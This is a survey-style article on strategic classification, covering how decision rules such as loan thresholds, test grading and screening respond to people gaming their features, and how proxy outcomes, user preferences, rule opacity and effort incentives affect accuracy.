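# Proxy objectives and misaligned outcome definitions in strategic classification

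## The classification game and the outcomes in it

Strategic classification is the study of how to learn a decision rule for people who may change their features in response to it. Features are the measurable facts the rule uses, such as a credit score, an exam result or the number of links in an e-mail. An institution (a lender, a university, the operator of a spam filter) fits the rule to past data and applies it to new cases. The people it classifies, called users, have a stake in the decision. If they know which features count, they can often change them with some money or effort. A borrower can open another credit card, and a student can retake a test. The field draws on game theory and machine learning and consists mostly of theorems, with a few experiments.

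An institution and its users often want different things. A lender wants to find solvent applicants, while most applicants just want the loan. How much harm this causes depends on how a model defines the "outcome", a word that papers use for several quantities. Most of the literature starts from a model that assumes these quantities coincide, which simplifies the mathematics but makes their differences easy to miss.

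### The game

That model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer with one of the first versions, a 2011 game about spam filtering. But the 2015 definition is the one that authors still reproduce, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates it with the players' original names.

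Hardt and colleagues begin with school admissions. Studies have found that a child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so a school could use that number to choose pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy many that nobody reads.

The game has two players, whom the paper calls Jury (the institution) and Contestant (the user). It runs in three steps.

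1. The institution publishes a rule h, which accepts or rejects every possible set of features x.
2. A user with features x sees the rule and moves to features x′, at a price c(x, x′). Staying put costs nothing.
3. The institution applies the rule to x′, and the user receives the decision h(x′).

The user's payoff is the value of the decision minus the cost of the change. The best response is the x′ that makes this difference as large as possible:

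Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ h(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

Hardt and colleagues code acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a user gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected. If the codes are 1 and 0, the gain is 1. Either coding works as long as the costs are on the same scale. Users whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. A rejected user moves only if reaching some accepted point costs less than this gain, and stays if the two are equal. The users who move are therefore those just short of acceptance, and they move to the accepted point with the lowest cost.

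The institution's payoff is the share of users whom it classifies correctly after they have responded. The strategic error is the remaining share:

strategic error of h = Pr[ h(Δ(x)) ≠ Y ]

Y is the label of the user who started at x, such as whether that person repays. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, give nearly the same two-line model. The institution commits to its rule before the user responds, so this is a Stackelberg game with the institution as leader and the user as follower. A sensible institution therefore accounts for Δ when choosing h.

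The game assumes that users know the rule exactly, and that the institution knows the cost function and has labelled examples from before anyone responded. The institution never sees a user's original features. If it did, as Levanon and Rosenfeld point out, any change to them would be futile. The assumption about users is weaker than the one about the institution. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey from March 2025, Podimata calls it far from the truth, since people seldom fully know the rules they adapt to.

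Hardt and colleagues solve the game for separable costs, which have the form c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. In the school example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of fifty books, and going from 100 to 50 is free. With separable costs, a threshold on c₂ works as well for the institution as any other rule. Everyone who can reach an accepted point at a cost below 2 ends up accepted, so who a rule accepts after users respond depends only on the lowest c₂ among its accepted points. The learning algorithm therefore tries different thresholds on the old data, counts the errors each would make once everyone within reach had moved up, and keeps the one with the fewest.

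This result depends on a rather special cost function. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that under separable costs, moving between any two points must be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even well-behaved ones such as distances, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

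"Strategic Classification" also reports an experiment on 7,076 short user reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. The algorithm was trained on a handwritten cost function, which assumed that adding words is easy for a spammer and gaining followers is hard. Simulated spammers then responded under a somewhat different cost function. The algorithm classified more reviews correctly than a standard linear classifier, even with little gaming and a badly specified cost function. This is decent evidence that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but because the spammers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real ones behave.

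### Accuracy against the original features

The label Y in the strategic error belongs to x, the user's features before responding. Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that the institution seeks accuracy on the original input. Podimata writes the same objective as a loss between h⋆(x), the "ground truth" at the original features, and the decision at the altered ones. Each user's true label is therefore fixed before anyone responds, and the user's response can only obscure it.

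When labels are fixed, users' responses hurt the institution only if those users are unqualified, because accepting a qualified user is correct even if she changed her features to get accepted. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes this asymmetry, which explains why so much of the early work amounts to raising the acceptance threshold.

A true classifier h⋆ is a function from features to quality, so it can be evaluated at x′ as well as at x. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) remark in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that such a function, read literally, is the strongest possible causal model, in which features determine quality without noise. On that reading, the parents who buy books really would produce a better student. The 2015 model avoids this conclusion because its payoff evaluates h⋆ at x. Hardt and colleagues thus assume,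 rather than derive, that responses are cosmetic.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) consider both the usual strategic error and a second one, Pr[ h(x′) ≠ Y(x′) ], which draws the label at the new features x′. The second is needed if effort can change the outcome. They write that the usual definition "implicitly assumes labels are immutable".

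Ordinary machine learning assumes that the model does not affect the process that generates the data, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*. The 2015 strategic classification game partly relaxed this assumption by letting features change in response to the model while labels stayed fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's wider framework allows a deployed model to shift both the features and the labels in a population.

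### Four things that "outcome" can mean

A loan decision involves at least four quantities that someone could reasonably call the outcome.

| Quantity | In a loan decision |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome, V | The borrower is truly solvent |
| Recorded label, Y | The borrower does not default within twelve months |
| Decision, h(x) | The lender grants the loan |
| What the user values | Having the money, less the cost of qualifying for it |

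Any two of these can differ. A borrower who pays for a year and defaults in the fourteenth month has a good Y and a bad V. An applicant who raises her score, gets the loan and defaults in the third month has a favourable decision but a bad Y. A user may also care about something other than a favourable decision, such as a correct one.

The field's vocabulary tends to blur the first two rows. Hardt and colleagues refer to a "true classifier", Podimata refers to ground truth, and *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) uses the term "true attribute". In practice, an institution trains on a column in a database. The word "true" makes it easy to overlook that this column may not hold the truth the institution is after.

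### Goodhart's law, gaming and improvement

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Hardt and colleagues use a looser version, in which a measure that becomes the public's goal stops being a good measure. In the school example, books predicted success in homes where parents bought them for other reasons, but the school's rule gives parents a new reason to buy them that has nothing to do with success.

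Goodhart himself has since co-written a model in which published rules can still work, though his law is sometimes read as saying they are hopeless. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a linear prediction on clean data and then applies it to people who can inflate their features at a known cost. If that cost is quadratic and the same for every feature, each person's prediction is too high by the same amount, the sum of the squared coefficients divided by the cost parameter. A statistician who knows this can subtract that amount from the intercept, which makes the predictions as good as before. People still inflate their features at a cost to themselves, but to no effect. In this model, the regularity therefore collapses only if the statistician fails to anticipate the response, although correcting for it requires knowing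 the costs.

Users' responses to a classifier are described as gaming or improvement. Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as the use of methods that break no rule but give a person an unintended advantage. This definition doesn't mention an outcome, but later ones do. For Miller and colleagues, a response is improvement if it changes the target variable Y for the better, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not Y. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) likewise defines gaming by an unchanged target label, while *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* defines both terms in relation to the true attribute.

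"Gaming" and "improvement" mean little until one names the reference outcome. Suppose a borrower covers her instalments for twelve months by borrowing elsewhere. She has improved if the outcome is Y, no default within a year, but she has gamed if it is V, solvency, and she may even be less solvent than before. Miller and colleagues concede that they judge responses from the decision-maker's side, and that the terms often carry a moral judgement (gaming is bad, improvement is good) that usually reflects the interests of whoever operates the system.

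### A loan example

Suppose loan applicants have initial scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. Those with initial scores of 6 or more repay, and the others default. A loan is worth 1 to any applicant, and raising one's score by a point costs 0.5, so no applicant will raise it by more than 2 points. Raising a score doesn't change whether the applicant repays, so every response is pure gaming with respect to Y.

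If nobody responded to it, a threshold of 6 would be perfect. The lender would accept the top 40% of applicants, all of whom repay. Once applicants know the threshold, everyone who starts between 4 and 6 moves up to 6. The lender now accepts 60% of applicants, and a third of those it accepts will default. Applicants with a score of exactly 6 were safe borrowers in the old data, but in the new data a fifth of all applicants have that score and practically none of them will repay, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

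Suppose the lender sets the threshold at 8 instead. Applicants who start between 6 and 8 move up to 8. Those below 6 would need more than 2 points, so they stay where they are. The lender accepts 40% and makes no errors.

| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted, would default | Refused, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 30% | 0% | 10% |

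For any threshold t between 2 and 10 the accepted applicants are those who start above t − 2, and the strategic error is |t − 8|/10. (An applicant who starts at exactly t − 2 is indifferent, and papers break the tie differently, but a single point on the scale has no share of the population.)

Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, for linear rules and linear costs, the institution should raise its threshold by the benefit of acceptance times the largest score increase possible per unit of cost. In the example, that is 1 × 1/0.5, or 2 points, which moves the threshold from 6 to 8. The strategic error of the raised threshold then equals the error that the old threshold would have had if nobody had responded. Gaming therefore doesn't reduce the lender's accuracy, provided that the lender knows the costs and that everyone faces the same ones. If costs differed and half of the applicants faced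 a cost of 1 per point, that half could raise their scores by only one point, and no threshold would bring the error below 5%.

### What the model assumes

Four assumptions are at work in this example at once, and each of them ties together two things that could differ.

All users want acceptance. Levanon and Rosenfeld call this a key working assumption of the field, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) still assumes that users seek a positive classification "irrespective of their true label". An applicant with a score of 4 wants the loan as much as one with a score of 9, even though she will default on it. Her utility is the value of the decision minus the cost of changing her features, so the model leaves out any harm that a default might do her.

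The label is fixed, so an applicant who goes from 5 to 6 remains a defaulter whether she opened a credit card or paid off her debts. Podimata uses opening a credit card as the standard example of gaming, and it is a fair one, but paying off debts looks more like becoming a safer borrower.

Hardt and colleagues also treat the label as what the institution intends, and their payoff has no separate symbol for V. If default within twelve months is a poor guide to solvency, the lender at threshold 8 still has a strategic error of zero and could not detect the problem from its own accounts.

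Finally, the lender's goal in this game is accuracy. The strategic error gives equal weight to refusing a borrower who would have repaid and accepting one who defaults, though few lenders would. It also leaves out what users spend on gaming. The literature calls the average cost to qualified users the social burden. At threshold 8 the lender's accuracy is perfect, but a fifth of all applicants, all creditworthy, spend 0.5 on average to get loans that they would have received for nothing if nobody gamed.

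## What users are assumed to want

In the standard game, a user's payoff is the decision h(x′) minus the cost of moving from x to x′. That formula says two things about her at once: she wants to be accepted, and she knows the rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld loosen both by replacing h(x′) with a more general term, the perceived utility ũ(x′, z):

Δ(x, z) = argmax over x′ of [ ũ(x′, z) − c(x, x′) ]

Here z is side information that only the user has, such as the label she prefers, a guess about her own label, or what she has heard about other people's decisions. She uses z to choose x′ but never submits it, so the institution can't use it when it applies the rule. The perceived utility is what she believes she will get. Her true utility, what she actually gets, must be defined separately. If z is misleading, she may make a change that leaves her worse off, and Δ is then, strictly speaking, no longer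 a best response.

The standard game has no side information and sets ũ = h(x′). If the decisions are coded +1 and −1, h(x′) is twice the indicator 1{h(x′) = 1}, minus one, where the indicator is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising h(x′) − c is therefore the same as maximising 1{h(x′) = 1} − ½c, which makes it easy to change what the user wants.

| The user wants | Side information z | Perceived utility |
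|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | None | 1{h(x′) = 1} |
| A wrong decision | Her true label y | 1{h(x′) ≠ y} |
| A label of her own choosing | The preferred label z | 1{h(x′) = z} |
| Acceptance, without knowing the rule | Other people's features and decisions, from which she estimates ĥ | 1{ĥ(x′) = 1} |
| A correct decision | A guess ỹ at her true label | 1{h(x′) = ỹ} |

Most of the cases in the table come from one model with different values of z. Users want acceptance when z = 1, an error when z = −y, and a correct classification when z = ỹ. The user who has to estimate the rule is a different case, because she has the same goal as users in the standard game and is only mistaken about how to achieve it.

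### Users who prefer different labels

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* gives each user a number r, which measures how much she prefers the label +1 to the label −1. She receives r if the rule labels her +1 and nothing otherwise, minus her costs. She will therefore accept a cost of up to |r| to get the label she prefers, which is −1 if r is negative. The motivating example is COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when US health authorities had simple rules for who should get a test. People who could work from home and had leave benefits wanted to know whether they were infected. Some people with lower incomes and no leave preferred not to be tested because they feared losing their pay.

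Suppose, for example, that a screening score runs evenly from 0 to 10, exactly the people who start at 6 or above are infected, and nobody will shift their score by more than 2 points. If everyone wants the test, this is the loan example again, and a threshold of 8 makes no errors. Now suppose that half of the people at every score understate their symptoms to avoid the test. At a threshold of 8, all of them avoid it, although 40% of them are infected, so the strategic error is 20% instead of zero.

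Lowering the threshold to 4 catches every infected avoider, but the uninfected people who want a test and start between 2 and 6 now get one, so the error is again 20%. Every threshold between 4 and 8 gives the same error and changes only who is misclassified. Raising the threshold, the standard remedy for gaming, works only because everyone in the standard game tries to move in the same direction. Knowing every r in the training data wouldn't fix the threshold rule either, because r is still hidden when the institution applies it.

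*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* examines how users' preferences affect the data and computation needed to learn a rule. It defines a strategic VC dimension, the largest number of users to whom the available rules can assign every possible combination of labels after the users respond. An institution needs more training examples as this dimension grows. For some classes of rules, varied preferences can make it arbitrarily larger than the ordinary VC dimension. For linear rules on d features, it is at most d + 1 whatever users want, provided that a given change is equally difficult from any starting point. Finding the best linear rule is NP-hard with general preferences, but it can be done efficiently if every user with label −1 wants acceptance more than any user with label +1 does.

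### Users who want a wrong prediction

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, assume that the opponent only wants the classifier to be wrong. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) think this assumption is usually too pessimistic. A person who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from some misclassifications than from others, and a seller who wants a product to look expensive gains nothing from an error that makes it look cheap.

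In one approach, the institution names a set U of utilities that the opponent might have and trains the classifier against the worst of them. If U contains every possible utility, the worst one rewards any wrong label, and the method becomes adversarial training. If U contains only the utility of an opponent who wants nothing, the method becomes ordinary training.

The experiments use image classifiers and simulated opponents. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, a normally trained network classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for an opponent who may not exist, lowered this to 79.8%. Another network was trained on the assumption that opponents gain only from confusing animals with vehicles. Against such opponents it scored 73.4%, 6 points higher than the adversarially trained network's 67.4%. But when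 the assumption was wrong and the opponent wanted any error at all, it scored 33.4%, about 12 points lower than the adversarially trained network's 45.5%.

### Users who have to estimate the rule

Lenders often keep their scoring formulas secret, and people try to work them out. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring system. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a user who sees the features of m other people and the decisions made about them, fits an estimate ĥ to this data, and responds to ĥ as if it were the rule. It defines the price of opacity as the strategic error when users respond to their estimates, minus the strategic error when they respond to the rule itself.

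Even small errors in users' estimates of the rule can greatly increase the strategic error. In the lender example, the threshold is 8, and creditworthy applicants who start between 6 and 8 have to move up to 8. If they all believe the threshold is 7.9, they stop there and the lender refuses every one of them. The strategic error rises from zero to 20%, although the real and estimated rules disagree about only 1% of applicants before anyone moves. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 8.1, the lender loses only those who start between 6 and 6.1, an error of 1%. A slight underestimate does much more harm than a slight overestimate because users move no further than they think they need to.

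Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the users whose final decision depends on whether they know the rule. They prove that every user in this set is accepted if the institution publishes the rule and refused if it doesn't. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each qualified member of the set and removes one for each unqualified member. The published rule wrongly accepts all the unqualified members, so their share of all users can't exceed that rule's strategic error. This makes the price of opacity positive whenever the whole set's share is more than twice that error.

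In a simulation with normally distributed scores, users' estimates were nearly perfect once they had seen about 30 examples, but the price of opacity levelled off at around 0.3. A further test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, with simulated responses and Prosper's own risk scores as labels. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when users saw few examples and still about 4 when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule refused roughly half of the positively labelled applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. One applicant in the Prosper test would have got the loan without changing her features. She changed them because all but one of her network contacts had been refused, and the rule then refused her too, so her true utility fell even though her perceived utility had risen.

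Ghalme and colleagues take this as a reason for firms to publish their rules. The loss arises because a lender that hides its rule no longer knows how applicants will respond. They prove that if the lender knew what estimate applicants would form of each possible rule, it could learn much as it does in the standard game.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the institution shapes what users believe by announcing a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Users move only if they can reach a point that every rule in the set accepts. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, so a candidate who is weak in one has to prepare for both or give up. On synthetic data, a linear classifier trained without accounting for users' responses reached 62.9% strategic accuracy, and one that anticipated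 responses to a fully public rule reached 88.4%. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%.

These gains are consistent with the case for publishing, because here the institution chooses the uncertainty and can predict its effect. That prediction depends on users being exactly this cautious. A candidate who prepares only for the topic they think is more likely would make the prediction wrong. Hikri and Rosenfeld acknowledge that users might weigh probabilities instead, and that the institution couldn't observe their beliefs.

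### Users who want a correct prediction

A lender makes predictions about its applicants, but a search engine or a recommendation system makes them for its users, who want the predictions to be right. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a problem incentive-aligned if there is a rule h such that, for every available rule h′,

Pr[ h(Δ(x, z)) ≠ y ] ≤ Pr[ h′(x) ≠ y ]

The inequality holds when some rule does at least as well on modified features as the best rule does on unmodified ones. The paper introduces this as the situation in which strategic behaviour helps both the institution and its users. But the inequality compares only the institution's error in the two cases, and doesn't include what users spend or their true utility.

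The condition is so weak that the loan example meets it. A threshold of 8 has no strategic error, which equals the best that any threshold could do if nobody responded. By the definition, the lender and its applicants therefore have aligned incentives, even though every applicant wants the loan whether or not she can repay it, and the creditworthy ones spend money for nothing. Hikri and Rosenfeld cite a more general known result, that in standard strategic classification the best attainable accuracy is the same with and without responses. A strict inequality would exclude these cases, but the definition would still not account for what users want.

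Suppose users want what the institution wants. A language school places students in a beginner or an advanced course by a test score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The score indicates the wrong course for 5% of students who score below 3 or above 7, and for 30% of those who score between 3 and 7. If nobody adjusts her score, the best threshold is 5, and the school misplaces 15% of students.

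Students want the right course, and each has a guess about her level that is wrong with probability ε, independently of her score and her true level. Being in the right course adds 1 to her utility. Each point by which she changes her score, by cramming or by deliberately answering wrong, subtracts 0.5, so she is willing to move it by up to 2 points. Everyone who starts between 3 and 7 can therefore get the course she thinks is right, and the school misplaces a share ε of them. It places the other 60% of students by score and misplaces 5% of them. Altogether the school misplaces 0.4ε + 0.03 of its students. When ε is at most 30%, this share is at most 15% and the problem is incentive-aligned.

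| Students wrong about their level (ε) | Misplaced, nobody responds | Misplaced, students respond | Misplaced, students choose their course | Average spent on responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 3.8% | 2% | 0.062 |
| 10% | 15% | 7% | 10% | 0.068 |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 20% | 0.076 |
| 40% | 15% | 19% | 40% | 0.092 |

With ε at 20%, the condition holds and the school does better because students respond, but the students do worse. Adjusting their scores saves 4% of them from the wrong course, which is worth 0.04 per student on average, but they spend 0.076 on the adjustments. Once ε exceeds 12.5%, students as a group would be better off if none of them could adjust their scores.

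At the other end of the table, students who know themselves well would do better to ignore the school. Levanon and Rosenfeld prove that a user's own guess is more accurate if ε is below the rule's error rate among users who can't change their decision, which is 5% here. In a simulation with four clusters of synthetic data, they also found a region where users' guesses beat the system's predictions even though the definition was satisfied. Counting costs strengthens the case for ignoring the school. When ε is 10%, the test places students more accurately than any other arrangement in the table, with 7% misplaced, but adding the money spent brings the average loss to 0.138 per student, compared with 0.10 if students chose their own course.

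Moving doesn't change a student's level of Spanish, so all the students who move are gaming with respect to the label. But for moderate ε, their gaming makes the school's decisions more accurate, because a student who makes the effort to move reveals something about her level that the score didn't show.

### Training when users move to the boundary

Studying users who want correct decisions also reveals a technical problem that affects the standard game. A learning algorithm can't easily minimise the strategic error directly, because the error changes in jumps and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the rule. For a linear rule, which accepts if w·x ≥ 0, the usual substitute is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}. It penalises a wrong decision more the further the user is from the boundary, and also penalises a correct decision if the user is too close to the boundary. This favours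 rules with a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest user, which tend to stay accurate on new data.

The obvious way to adapt the hinge loss, replacing the features x with the modified features x′, gives no training signal from users who move, although theirs are the responses that training should anticipate. Users change their features as little as they can, so anyone who moves stops right on the boundary, where w·x′ = 0 and the hinge loss is 1 whether the decision is right or wrong. If the algorithm shifts the boundary slightly, those users shift with it, and their loss is still 1. The margin doesn't help either, because it is zero for every rule that makes anyone move.

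Levanon and Rosenfeld go back to the original features and move the boundary instead. When users want a label z and the cost of a change is the distance moved, their strategic hinge is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2z‖w‖)}

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The added term shifts the boundary by 2 units, the furthest anyone will go, in the direction that suits the user. Take ‖w‖ = 1 and a user with label +1 who knows it.

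| Starting score w·x | Final decision | Hinge on modified features | Strategic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| −1.9 | Correct | 1 | 0.9 |
| −2.1 | Wrong | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The strategic hinge distinguishes a user who reaches the boundary easily from one who barely makes it. Its formula also doesn't include the user's best response, so standard gradient methods can minimise it. Setting z = 1 gives the version for users who want acceptance, which Hikri and Rosenfeld describe as a common choice in the field. For other kinds of side information, Levanon and Rosenfeld define the margin as the distance from x to the nearest starting point that would lead to a different decision for a user with the same z.

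Experiments on synthetic data compared the strategic hinge loss with the hinge loss on modified features, for users who wanted to be accepted, misclassified or correctly classified. In easy settings, both losses came close to the best possible accuracy when trained on all the data, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples to get there. In a harder setting with users who wanted acceptance, the hinge on modified features never reached the best possible accuracy.

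Their other experiment simulates a recommendation service, using real data from 290 users who each rated 40 of 300 coats. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions would fit the n coats they already knew. The strategic hinge improved accuracy over the ordinary hinge from n = 4 onwards, and by 6.4% at n = 24 for users who adjusted their profiles in the way the system assumed. For users who adjusted them in other ways, the gain levelled off at 3.8%, so the strategic hinge evidently tolerates some error about how users respond. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether users benefit, since it measures accuracy and doesn't include the effort of adjusting a profile.

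### What the institution has to know about its users

An institution that assumes every user wants acceptance doesn't have to find out what users want, but it will overlook errors caused by users who want to avoid acceptance. In the testing example, health authorities who assumed that everyone wanted a test would choose a threshold of 8 and expect no errors, but they would miss every infected person who preferred not to be tested.

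The more general models need z, which appears in the strategic hinge itself. Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that the institution knows z during training, because otherwise the response isn't well defined from the institution's side. They suggest collecting it as institutions collect labels, for instance by making an effort to ask users. But a label such as a missed payment appears in a bank's records whatever the borrower says, while no such record exists for a preference. People who avoid a test for fear of losing their income may not admit it to the authority that runs the testing. And a lender can't know what an applicant believes about a secret rule without knowing whose decisions she has heard about.

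Where interests align, it's odd for the institution to learn z during training and then do without it. The language school could ask each new student which course she thinks is right for her, and she would have little reason to lie. Under the model, the school can't ask, and she can express her view only by spending money or effort to change her score. A lender couldn't rely on applicants' answers, since every applicant would say she is solvent.

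## Proxy features and where users put their effort

An institution may know what its users want without knowing how they will try to get it. A student who wants a good grade can learn the material, memorise tricks for one exam format or cheat, and her teacher sees only the scores. The standard game doesn't distinguish between these actions, because it treats every change of features as a distortion that leaves the label unchanged. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start from the idea that a test also exists to make people study. The institution in their model wants users to spend effort on some actions and not on others. It doesn't try to classify anyone correctly, and the model contains no label Y. Podimata counts this as a separate strand of the field, concerned with improvement instead of robustness to gaming.

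### Effort, features and scores

Each user has a budget of B units of effort and divides it among several actions. If e_j is the effort she puts into action j, then feature i takes the value

F_i = f_i( Σ_j α_ji e_j )

The rate α_ji is the amount that a unit of action j contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. Kleinberg and Raghavan draw the rates as an effort graph, with a weighted line from each action to every feature it contributes to. The institution sees the features but not the effort. It publishes a rule that turns features into a score, and the user divides her effort budget among the actions to get the highest score she can.

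The rule must be monotone. A user with higher values on every feature must never get a lower score, and there must always be at least one feature whose increase would raise the score, so that users spend their whole budget. The simplest monotone rules are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight of zero or more (with at least one weight above zero) and add the results.

The features are proxies, and several actions can raise the same one. If a review site ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors, an owner can move up by improving the food or by buying fake reviews and check-ins, and the site can't distinguish the two. But better food raises both numbers, while fake reviews raise only the rating and fake check-ins raise only the visitor count.

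### The classroom example

Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the model to a course with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both scores, or she can cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 points to the test score if she cheats, 3 points to the homework score if she copies, and 2 points to each score if she studies. If only one of the two scores counted, she would gain more by cheating or copying than by studying. But if the grade is the sum of the two scores, a unit of effort adds 4 points when spent studying and only 3 when spent cheating or copying, so a student who cares only about her grade puts all her effort into studying.

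The weights on the test and homework scores affect where students put their effort. If the test counts for a share w of the grade, a unit of effort earns 2 points when spent on studying, 3w when spent on cheating on the test, and 3(1 − w) when spent on copying homework. Studying earns the most as long as w is between one third and two thirds. If a teacher who distrusts homework lets the test count for 70%, students will cheat on the test, because cheating then earns 2.1 points per unit of effort.

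Now suppose studying adds only 1 point to each score. Instead of studying for one unit, a student could spend a third of a unit on cheating and a third on copying. Her scores would be the same, and she would have a third of a unit left to raise them further. She does better this way under every monotone grading scheme, so no such scheme can make her study.

The same reasoning works for any rates. Let studying add s_T to the test score and s_W to the homework score, and let cheating add c_T and copying c_W to their respective scores. A student can replace a unit of study with s_T/c_T units of cheating and s_W/c_W units of copying. She saves effort by doing so if

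s_T/c_T + s_W/c_W < 1

and then no monotone rule makes her study. If the sum is 1 or more, some linear rule does.

| Points that studying adds to each score | Dishonest effort that replaces one unit of study | Test weights that make students study |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 17% to 83% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% only |
| 1 | 0.67 | None |

At exactly 50% in the third row, studying is only as good for students as cheating and copying, and under the model's tie-breaking rule they then do what the teacher prefers.

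### Why a linear rule is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in every effort graph, if any monotone rule makes users choose a given division of effort, then some linear rule does too. Linear rules can also induce every other division that uses only the same actions, though each may need different weights. An efficient algorithm finds the weights or shows that none exist.

The proof turns the substitution argument into a linear programme. For an action j, define its substitutability κ_j as the least total effort that produces at least as much of every feature as one unit of j:

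κ_j = min Σ_k y_k, subject to Σ_k α_ki y_k ≥ α_ji for every feature i, and y ≥ 0

One unit of effort on j can always replace itself, so κ_j is never above 1. If κ_j is below 1, a user who puts any effort into j could replace it with less effort elsewhere and use the remainder to raise her score, so she never chooses j under a monotone rule.

The harder half of the proof covers κ_j = 1. Every linear programme has a dual with the same optimal value, and here the dual is a search for weights β:

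max Σ_i β_i α_ji, subject to Σ_i β_i α_ki ≤ 1 for every action k, and β ≥ 0

This dual programme chooses weights that make a unit of action j earn as much as possible while no action earns more than 1. If κ_j = 1, the dual's value is also 1, so under some weights j earns 1 and no other action earns more. The linear rule uses those weights. In the classroom where studying adds 1 point to each score, the best weights are 1/3 on each score. A unit of studying then earns 2/3, which equals the amount of dishonest effort that can replace it, while a unit of cheating earns 1.

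Diminishing returns leave κ_j unchanged because they multiply both sides of each feature's constraint by the same slope. Whether the teacher can make students study therefore doesn't depend on the students' budget or on the shape of the returns, although the right weights do. For a combination of actions, the programme also finds the mix of those actions that is easiest to replace, and a linear rule can induce the combination only if no substitute for that mix takes less effort.

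### Several kinds of good effort

Suppose a course has an essay and a lab report, and the teacher wants students to do honest work on both. Each unit of effort spent on honest work adds 3 points to the piece the student works on, while each unit spent buying answers from a website adds 2 points to each piece. If only the essay counts toward the grade, honest work on it adds 3 points to the grade and buying answers adds 2, so students write their own essays. The same is true of the lab report if only that counts. But if each piece counts for half the grade, honest work on either one adds 1.5 points and buying answers adds 2, so students buy the answers.

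No other monotone rule solves this problem. A student who splits one unit evenly between the essay and the lab report gains 1.5 points on each, but she could get the same gains from three quarters of a unit of buying. The teacher can therefore get a student to do honest work on the essay or the lab report, but not both. The example also shows that averaging two rules that work can produce one that fails, which makes it hard to find good rules by adjusting the weights gradually.

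If the teacher sets many assignments and websites sell answers to some pairs of them, the teacher can induce honest work on any set of assignments that contains no such pair. Graph theory calls such a set an independent set, and finding the largest one is a standard NP-hard problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this construction to prove that choosing the best inducible division of effort is NP-hard in general, even if the institution's objective is concave, which usually makes optimisation easy. The problem becomes tractable if only a few actions are acceptable or if one rule can induce all the acceptable actions together.

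An institution may also want its scores to predict an outcome. Finding the weights that best fit past outcomes, among those that induce only acceptable effort, is again NP-hard in general, but it is easy when only one action is acceptable.

### Different students and different costs

The linear-rule theorem covers a single user, or many who all turn effort into features at the same rates. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson et al., 2020) shows that the theorem fails when those rates differ. In the paper's example, some students can cheat only on the homework and others only on the test. A unit of effort spent cheating adds 9 points to the score the student can fake. A unit spent studying adds p points to that score and 4 points to the other.

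If p is 6, equal weights work, since studying earns 10 and cheating earns 9. If p is 4, no linear rule works, because shifting weight towards either the test or homework tempts the students who can cheat on it. The teacher can still get everyone to study by grading each student on the lower of her two scores. Each student can cheat only on a score that is already as high as her other one, so cheating doesn't raise her grade.

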